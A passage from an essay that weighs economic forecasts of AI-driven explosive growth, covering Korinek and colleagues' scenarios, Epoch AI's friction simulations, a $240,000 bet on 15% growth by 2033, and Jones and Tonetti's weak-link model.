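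The condition on research looks too strict. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, which sets ε at 0.5, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. Faster research contributes well under 1% to labour productivity, because it still depends on physical tasks. Growth can therefore reach double digits for a while just from machines replacing workers quickly. Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to this scenario, and their model leaves out some of the feedback from research to automation, so it cannot produce a singularity.

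Some evidence also suggests that ordinary economic frictions matter less than one might think. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* describes simulations in which adding labour-market frictions, nervous investors and underinvestment in research slowed growth less than Epoch AI had expected. It concludes that we should not be very confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it is impossible.

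Moll has bet money on his view. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho will lose $240,000 if American income per person grows by 15% or more in a single year by the end of 2033. If it doesn't, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others will lose $60,000. At these odds, the bet favours MacAskill's side only if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

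The bet concerns the next few years, and Moll and Imas say they are making no claim about 2080 or 2100. Events by 2033 are unlikely to show whether some tasks will always need people, which decides the long run in the simulations by Jones and Tonetti. If machines improve at the pace of private business, an economy headed for an explosion and one headed for very slow growth look the same for 75 years, but growth nears 10% by 2040, about when the 15 years end, if machines improve at the pace of the computer industry. Even a model built around weak links therefore supports a confident forecast of single-digit growth only if machines improve much more slowly than computers have.
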